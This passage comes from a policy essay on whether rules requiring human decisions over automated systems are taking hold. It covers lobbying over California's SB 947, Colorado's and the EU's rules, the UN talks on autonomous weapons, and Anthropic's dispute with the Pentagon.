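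*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) starts from the lobbying rather than the law. It lists 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, which were coded by hand. The articles covered the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. "Regulation stifles innovation" was among the arguments that most often accompanied these instances. CalChamber made the same argument against SB 947, and Bolsonaro's veto message made a version of it in Brazil.

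These counts reflect what journalists notice more than what changes a law. Journalists may write several articles about a loud campaign that fails and none about a quiet agreement that removes a clause. Birhane and colleagues also chose articles from moments when AI companies were especially prominent, so the figures can't show how common such behaviour is at other times.

The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) examines the wording more directly by comparing the EU's Digital Omnibus with lobbying papers. It reports that seven of the eight changes it covers align closely with the positions of large technology companies. On automated decisions, however, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl judge that it was "mainly insurance sector lobbying that was decisive".

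The evidence offered for this is a request from the trade association Insurance Europe, which wanted the EU to clarify that Article 22 is a right that people can invoke and "not an ex-ante prohibition". The Commission's text instead kept the prohibition and loosened the exception for contracts. That change isn't in the quoted request, though the insurers may have asked for it elsewhere. The two positions are alike only in that both would loosen Article 22, which is too little to call the lobbying decisive.

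Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Higher spending does not show that the lobbying succeeded. A month after they published, the Council dropped the change to Article 22 in its first compromise text.

### California's higher trigger

The evidence that lobbying influenced the wording is fairly good for California's privacy regulations. The agency gave commenters' requests as one of its reasons for narrowing the definition. Love's warning about polite replies applies less here, because the binding text changed too.

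Yet the agency turned down business requests to narrow the rules further. Its board would have had little reason to keep such a demanding test of human involvement if it were simply doing as business asked.

The main rival explanations, the cost of the draft rules and Newsom's call for restraint, are not independent of lobbying, since CalChamber had a consultancy criticise the state's cost assessment and industry groups were pressing the board at the same time as the governor. Lobbying very probably helped to raise the trigger, but the published record doesn't show how much the companies, the governor and the budget figures each contributed.

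### What SB 947 lost, and why

Of all the changes to SB 947, the missing notices have the clearest explanation. Newsom objected to the notices when he vetoed SB 7, and a legislator who needs his signature has an obvious reason to leave them out.

CalChamber may have influenced that veto, since it had asked for one the month before and had made the same complaint about notices. But the complaint was valid, because a notice about every harmless scheduling tool would have told workers very little, and the governor could have seen that without being lobbied.

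Legislators had more than one reason to remove workers' right to sue. CalChamber's coalition warned of "costly litigation for even the smallest of employers", in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Public employers had similar worries, and the bill's opponents included Public Risk Innovation, Solutions, and Management, a body that helps public agencies insure themselves against claims. Lawsuits would also have added to the state's court costs. Any of these objections might have been enough to bring about the removal, so it is weak evidence of business influence in particular.

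The removal of contractors is harder to explain without lobbying. Newsom's objections to SB 7, as the committee reproduces them, concerned notices and customer ratings. Counties and school districts had little stake in whether Uber could cut off a driver without a review. Covering fewer workers would save the state money on handling complaints, but legislators could have saved that money in many other ways. In 2025, CalChamber had objected to covering contractors, and Uber and Lyft had the most to gain from their removal.

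The signed text shows signs of a late edit. It gives rights to an "employee", but one clause still protects a "worker", a term the text no longer defines, and another still mentions deactivation. These leftovers confirm that someone cut contractors from a bill written to include them, but not whether the companies insisted on the cut, the governor's staff asked for it, or the unions gave up the drivers to save the rest of the bill. Lobbying by the app companies and their allies is the most likely cause, but the case for it is based on motive, opportunity and the weakness of the alternatives, not on any document.

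Newsom's possible presidential ambitions explain why he signed the bill better than they explain the cuts to it. The union leaders who gathered in February wanted a stronger law, which gave him a reason to sign something, while the technology industry's political money gave him a reason to prefer a weaker version. Together, these pressures fit roughly what happened, but they would also fit several other bills, including one that covered drivers and had fewer remedies.

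### Colorado's qualifier

In Colorado, the governor's working group proposed the phrase "commercially reasonable" on 17 March 2026. A federal court blocked enforcement of the old law on 27 April, after the AI company xAI and the state's attorney general jointly asked it to, the National Law Review reports. The court order therefore can't be the source of the phrase, though it may have led legislators to act faster.

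The lawsuit also better explains what Colorado removed than what it qualified. xAI's main claims concerned the duties to prevent discrimination, and the rewrite made many of those claims moot by dropping the duties. A right to human review was not central to the case.

The remaining complaint, from companies and educational institutions, was that unlimited appeals would tie up their staff. This was a reasonable objection to the old wording, since a university that turns down thousands of applicants could have faced thousands of appeals. But legislators could have addressed the problem more narrowly, for example by limiting appeals where many people compete for a fixed number of places, as the failed 2025 bill would have done. The phrase they adopted also lets a bank or landlord object to the cost of a single review.

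Businesses therefore probably did obtain the qualifier, but in a negotiation that included consumer and civil rights groups. Those groups accepted the qualifier in return for keeping the review, so whether to call this lobbying is partly a matter of definition.

### One bill in 29

Business groups also claim influence. CalChamber told members in October 2025, in *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business*, that only one of the 29 bills it had labelled "Cost Drivers" had passed the legislature with its "most problematic provisions intact". Newsom then vetoed that bill, SB 7. The figure suggests that the Chamber stops nearly everything it opposes.

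The fact that only one of the 29 bills got through means little unless we know how many such bills fail anyway. Members introduced almost 2,400 bills that year, according to CalChamber (2025), and 917 of them, about 38%, reached the governor. At that rate, 11 of the 29 would have got through, so one looks remarkably low. But the 917 include many bills that nobody opposed. A costly and controversial bill would have worse odds even without the Chamber's opposition, because it also has to survive the appropriations committees and objections from counties, courts and the governor's finance staff.

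Nobody has published the rate at which bills of this kind would pass intact without the Chamber's opposition. If it were one in ten, and the bills' fates were independent, the chance that no more than one of the 29 would pass intact would be about 20%. If it were one in twenty, the chance would be about 57%, and the Chamber's record would be what one would expect if its lobbying had no effect.

The Chamber also chose the bills, decided which provisions were the most problematic and updated the list during the session as authors amended their bills. A bill that passed after losing one disputed clause could count as a success for the Chamber, no matter who had persuaded the author to drop it. Some of the defeated bills could still be considered the following year, because California's legislative sessions last two years. AB 1018, for example, stalled in 2025 and came back in 2026.

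A fairer test would compare bills the Chamber opposed with bills it left alone, matched for cost, subject and the strength of other opposition. It would also set the list of bills and disputed provisions at the start of the year. Without such rules, almost any outcome can count as a win. The Chamber opposed SB 947 in 2026, and the bill passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and became law. Under the Chamber's method, that could count as a defeat or, because the provisions on contractors and lawsuits were removed, as another bill that did not pass with its most problematic provisions intact.

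## Whether resistance can stop the norm from taking hold

CalChamber could count SB 947 as either a win or a loss, partly because nobody knows what will follow it. There are two general views of what early resistance does to a new norm. The veto-point view is that defenders of the status quo usually win because they need to succeed at only one stage, while advocates have to get through every stage. The delay view is that resistance slows or narrows a norm but seldom stops it, and that people who argue over how far a rule should reach have already partly accepted it.

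### What the two views predict

Broad support is often not enough when a proposal needs several separate approvals. If a bill has an 80% chance of getting through each of two committees, two chambers and a governor, it has only about a 33% chance of becoming law. The odds can be worse where everyone has to agree. If each of 128 states were 99% likely to accept a text, they would reach consensus only 28% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since they make the unrealistic assumption that each decision is independent of the others.

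However, advocates can try again. With a 33% chance each year, the bill would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once in three years, and any repeal would then have to pass the same five stages. But trying again helps only if something has changed. A governor who dislikes a notice requirement may sign the bill once its author removes the notices, but if a government rejects any treaty, it will reject the next draft too. Veto points should therefore produce lasting defeats mainly where the same actor keeps the veto and no amendment would satisfy it.

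Under both views, advocates will often lose at first, so an early defeat doesn't show which view is right. The views differ on what happens next. If the veto-point view is right, a blocked proposal should stay blocked until someone else holds the veto or the advocates find another forum, and opponents don't need to concede anything. If the delay view is right, blocked proposals should come back, opponents should move from disputing the rule to disputing what it covers, and a narrow first version should expand. Even actors who never accept the rule may start to behave as if it applied to them.

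The delay view is hard to refute because a patient enough observer can call almost any defeat a delay. In a note to *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield explains that he usually writes of "resistance" to new norms because the word suggests an attempt to stop a norm from maturing rather than to refine it. Older disputes offer some evidence about whether such attempts succeed.

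### Land mines, labour standards and the responsibility to protect

Campaigners against anti-personnel mines first tried the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 the members agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention. The final talks, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join, but they could no longer block a ban.

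Bloomfield adds that these objectors later largely followed the ban, especially by not selling mines. This supports the delay view, but the change has proved fragile. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, the United States agreed in 2024 to supply mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 five European states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

Opponents of global labour standards had more success. In the 1990s the United States and some European governments wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO) to link trade to basic labour standards. Many developing countries called this protectionism, the argument described in Payne's study, and because the WTO works by consensus, they could block the proposal. In Singapore in December 1996, ministers renewed their commitment to core labour standards but left the subject to the International Labour Organization, which does not run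 the trading system. Another American attempt failed in Seattle in 1999, and the WTO still has no rule linking trade to labour standards.

The Singapore text shows that an opponent's agreement in principle is not always progress. The opponents endorsed the labour standards in the same document that kept them out of trade law. But they won only at the WTO, because the United States and the EU later put labour clauses into many of their own trade agreements.

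The responsibility to protect fared differently. Nearly every government accepted the norm, but its most demanding part never became a duty. The international commission that devised the doctrine in 2001 asked the permanent members of the Security Council not to veto majority-backed action against mass atrocities unless their vital interests were at stake. Governments endorsed the doctrine at a UN summit in 2005 but left out this limit on the veto, and promised collective action only "on a case-by-case basis". In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, but Russia and China later vetoed a series of resolutions on Syria.

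| Norm | Could advocates go ahead without the resisters? | How specific was the demand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | Yes, by leaving the CCW | Very: no use, production or transfer | Treaty without the main military powers, which partly conformed |
| Labour standards in the WTO | No, because they wanted to use WTO rules | Moderately | Blocked there, adopted in some separate trade agreements |
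| Responsibility to protect | No, because the Security Council authorises force | Vague after 2005 | Wide acceptance, uneven practice |

The opponents' strength explains less than one might expect. The mine treaty's opponents failed to stop it even though they included the world's strongest armies, while Bloomfield tentatively suggests that whaling states lost the 1982 vote because all of them except Japan were fairly small. Whether advocates can act without their opponents' consent seems to matter more. How specific the demand is may then determine how much the norm changes behaviour, although three cases that differ in so many ways can't establish this.

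A human-decision requirement resembles the mine ban in one respect, because a legislature can impose it on employers who opposed it. Its wording is closer to that of the responsibility to protect, because it is much harder to establish whether a manager's review was "meaningful" than whether an army has laid a mine.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments' longest-running debate about human control of machines concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The debate began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a proposed mine ban had failed, and a formal group of experts took it over in 2017. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed non-binding guiding principles under which people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A review conference in 2021 failed to open treaty negotiations.

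The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, has been much more favourable than the talks in Geneva, where largely the same governments have reached a stalemate over the same weapons. It adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 one of its committees approved a third by 156 to 5, with the United States now joining Russia in opposition.

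The voting rule does not explain all of that difference. The resolutions called for consultations and reports, which are easy for a government to support. Some governments that voted yes might have hesitated to support a binding ban.

The contrast was sharper at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, where governments had to decide whether to negotiate. On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had asked for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes their plan for 25 days of talks in 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding agreement, and the United Kingdom did not back the fifty states' request.

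Among the opponents, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Business Software Alliance made an argument similar to Russia's against SB 947, saying that other rules already dealt with the problem. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision.

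Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day of the conference. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the mandate then shrank.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
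| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without that presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
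| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold's organisation, Lex International, campaigns for new international law, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. But the outcome he describes matches other reports. The expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide later whether it should be binding.

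The diplomats' draft changed in much the same way as several of the civilian rules. They replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" in about a day, while California's privacy agency took about eighteen months to move from "facilitate" to "replace". The agency's final rule binds businesses, whereas the diplomats agreed only to continue discussions.

### Whether the resisting governments gave anything up

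Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got the process they wanted, in which either can veto any binding rule.

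Nakamitsu's reading has some support in the earlier mandates. The members asked the experts to work on "possible measures" in 2021, "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and an instrument in 2026. Each mandate committed governments slightly more than the one before, as the delay view predicts. But this took five years, and the members still have not agreed that the text will be binding.

The forum's record supports Løvold. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian as noting that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in thirty years. The CCW did adopt a protocol in 2003 on clearing explosives left behind after wars, but that subject is less contentious than a weapon that armies want to buy.

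Neither major opponent has defended weapons that nobody controls. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a "human in the loop", meaning an operator who chooses each target. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

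An officer might launch a drone to search an area for an hour and destroy any tank it finds. This could satisfy the American policy, because the officer has judged the area, time and type of target suitable. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would forbid it. Similarly, a warehouse manager might choose the scoring software, set the threshold for dismissal and let the software send the letters. California's law forbids that, even though a person made the most important choices in advance.

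The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. An American official could accept that phrase but apply it only to the decision to launch. The two sides agree that people should be in charge, but disagree about whether they must control each attack or only the operation as a whole. Their shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that the norm is spreading.

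Activists say armed forces have already used drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few places, ABC News reports. By 2028 more armies may own such weapons and have trained their soldiers to depend on them. A treaty would then require more governments to give up equipment they already have, so delay could weaken the treaty even if it doesn't prevent one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

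Companies have taken both sides on autonomous weapons. In 2014 the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics pledged not to build armed robots that remove people from control, and in 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies urged the UN to protect the world from such weapons. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American weapons maker Anduril, has defended autonomy by comparing it with land mines, which cannot tell a school bus from a tank. His argument, like CalChamber's claim that software may be less biased than managers, is that the machine may do less harm than what it replaces.

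In 2026 the American government rejected terms set by the AI company Anthropic that prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had been one of four companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar terms, and it refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

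President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim".

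On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expected the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

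Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI was too unreliable for them, not because a person must always decide whether to kill. Its chief executive made this argument in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), where he also stressed how much the company already did for the military and wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. A copy of the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, includes his offer to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Because Anthropic relied on the accuracy argument for human control, it could drop its objection without changing its principles if the models became reliable enough.

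The Pentagon's supporters also appealed to human authority. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that those most accountable to the public should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". According to the article's headline, the military says humans make the final calls.

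Thayer's argument has merit because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not a software company's chief executive. But he also accepted that a company may decline the government's business, and the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought from a competitor. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic at all. That order is hard to justify by the need for public control of the armed forces, and the San Francisco judge blocked it.

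Other technology companies mostly supported Anthropic, but for their own reasons. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations argued that the government had turned a contract dispute into a security designation, ignored required procedures, confused contractors and threatened free speech. None of these arguments depends on who should control a weapon. TechNet also opposed SB 947. In both disputes it defended a company's freedom to set its own terms, which meant supporting Anthropic's limit on automation but opposing the legal limit in SB 947.

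Resistance works differently for a state than for an industry. Russia holds a veto in Geneva and can refuse to join any treaty that others write elsewhere. CalChamber has no vote in Sacramento and has to persuade a legislator or governor who also hears from the unions. If it loses, its members have to obey the law. The veto-point view should therefore predict outcomes better for weapons than for dismissals, and so far it has.

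A government also has power over its suppliers, so the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's business in a way that no employer could threaten California's legislature. Employers have their advantage after a law passes, because they carry out the reviews and often decide for themselves whether the rule applies.

### Scoring the civilian record

The table scores human-decision rules outside the military on five signs that a norm is taking hold, as of early December 2026.

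| Indicator | Signs that the norm is taking hold | Signs that it is not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws adopted | SB 947, Colorado's rewrite and California's privacy regulations; Article 22 survives so far | AB 1018 failed; the UK now allows more automation | Moderate progress |
| Vetoes reversed | Newsom signed SB 947 within a year of vetoing SB 7 | The signed law is narrower; Bolsonaro's 2019 veto still stands | Mixed |
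| Rules copied elsewhere | The EU spread one rule across its members; Brazil and Colorado provide for reviews | Brazil's law requires no human reviewer | Progress in Europe, too early in America |
| Opponents conceding the principle | CalChamber, SHRM and the Colorado Technology Association have all accepted some human role | CalChamber asked legislators to delete AB 1018's right of appeal | Real but uneven |
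| Compliance | Courts and regulators in Europe have acted against Uber and a Glovo subsidiary | The main American rules have not started | Unknown |

SB 947 is the best evidence for the delay view. Newsom held the veto in both years, so the proposal did not have to wait for a new governor. A strict veto-point view would not have predicted this, but it fits a looser version, because McNerney could meet most of Newsom's objections by amending the bill.

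Brazil fits the veto-point view better. The idea returned in the Senate's 2024 bill, but the law still does not require a human reviewer more than seven years after Bolsonaro's veto.

It is hard to judge whether other US states will copy SB 947, because Newsom signed it in September and most state legislatures do not meet again until January. A bill that borrowed only its title would be weak evidence that the norm is spreading. The evidence would be better if legislators in another state copied the duty to corroborate a dismissal and kept it after employers objected.

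Some opponents also conceded more than others. CalChamber expressed sympathy for dismissed workers but asked the governor to veto the bill that would have protected them, much as ministers in Singapore endorsed labour standards but kept them out of trade law. The Colorado Technology Association first tried to remove the right of appeal but then supported a bill that included human review, a larger concession because the review could cost its members money.

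Actual compliance should matter most, but there is less evidence about it than about anything else. The low rates of audit publication under New York City's law on hiring software are discouraging, but that law does not require human review, so they cannot show how managers in California will behave.

To measure compliance, the Labor Commissioner could randomly sample dismissals, including those in which employers denied relying on software. Investigators would check what each reviewer read, how long the review took and whether the worker had a chance to explain. They should also have someone else decide a sample of the cases from scratch, which would help show whether a reviewer rarely overturns the software because the reviewer is careless or because the software is good.

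### A norm that spreads while its demands shrink

Counting laws could hide a third outcome, in which more places adopt the norm but each requires less. Suppose software influences 100 dismissals in each state. If one state has a law that covers 80 of them, and employers carry out a real review in three quarters of those, there are 60 real reviews. If ten states instead have a weaker law that covers 20 dismissals in each, with real reviews in a quarter of those, there are only 50 in total, even though ten times as many states have a law.

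Under some of the changes in California and the American policy on weapons, a person still makes a decision, but it may not be the one that advocates cared about. SB 947 lets a reviewer corroborate a dismissal with the data that the software used, and the privacy regulations exempt a manager who reads the file but always defers to the score. The weapons policy gives "human judgment" an even looser meaning.

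The trend is not uniform. Colorado's rewrite added a standard for reviewers, and the UK wrote "meaningful human involvement" into its statute. The European Court of Justice widened Article 22 to cover some credit scores, long after legislators had first adopted the rule. That ruling is the best evidence that courts can later broaden a narrow rule.

Whether a weak law helps or harms the norm depends on what people do with it. Unions in California can now ask legislators to add app drivers to an existing law, which is probably easier than passing a new one. But a weak law can also make the problem look solved, as Green warned. If that is the usual effect, strengthening weak laws should be harder than passing strong ones in other states.

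### How to tell delay from defeat

The effect of a two-year wait depends on what happens if nobody agrees on anything more. SB 947's duties begin on 1 July 2027 unless legislators change them, and the EU AI Act's postponed duties on human oversight begin that December. Opponents of either would have to win another vote to stop them, so the wait is closer to a delay than a defeat. In the weapons talks, the same wait is closer to a defeat, because if governments fail to agree by the end of 2028, there will be no treaty and the resisting states will not have to do anything.

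A second postponement would change that assessment. The EU has postponed the oversight duties once, by sixteen months. If it postponed them again for the same reasons, the delays would start to look like a way to avoid the rule. The same would be true if California suspended SB 947 before anyone could measure its effects.

Opponents' reactions to amendments also help show whether they want a workable law or no law. A group that wants a workable law should object less after legislators make a change it asked for, such as the higher trigger in SB 947, which CalChamber's coalition had requested. If the group raises a new objection each time legislators meet the last one, it is probably trying to stop the law altogether, unless the new objections are about newly added clauses.

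How firms set up their operations while a rule is delayed matters as much as what they say about it. A bank that has already let its loan officers go would have a stronger case for another postponement than one that kept them. Researchers could track staffing alongside the bills, since a delay becomes more like a defeat for the rule as the changes firms have made get more expensive to reverse.

For weapons, the decisive evidence would be a move to another forum. Supporters could follow Canada's example and negotiate outside the CCW, or they could use the General Assembly, which voted by majority in 2016 to convene talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, so the test would then be whether they changed their behaviour anyway, as opponents of the mine treaty did for a time. If supporters are still waiting for consensus in Geneva after 2028,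 the veto-point view will be the better explanation.

Three legislative sessions would be a reasonable period for judging whether the norm has taken hold for dismissals. By the end of 2029, California should have brought some cases under SB 947, and legislators in other states will have had time to copy it. If several states have adopted a similar duty by then and sampled reviews show managers questioning the software, Newsom's first veto will look like a delay of about a year. If no other state has followed and reviewers are approving nearly everything unread, opponents will have won most of what they wanted, even with SB 947 still in force.
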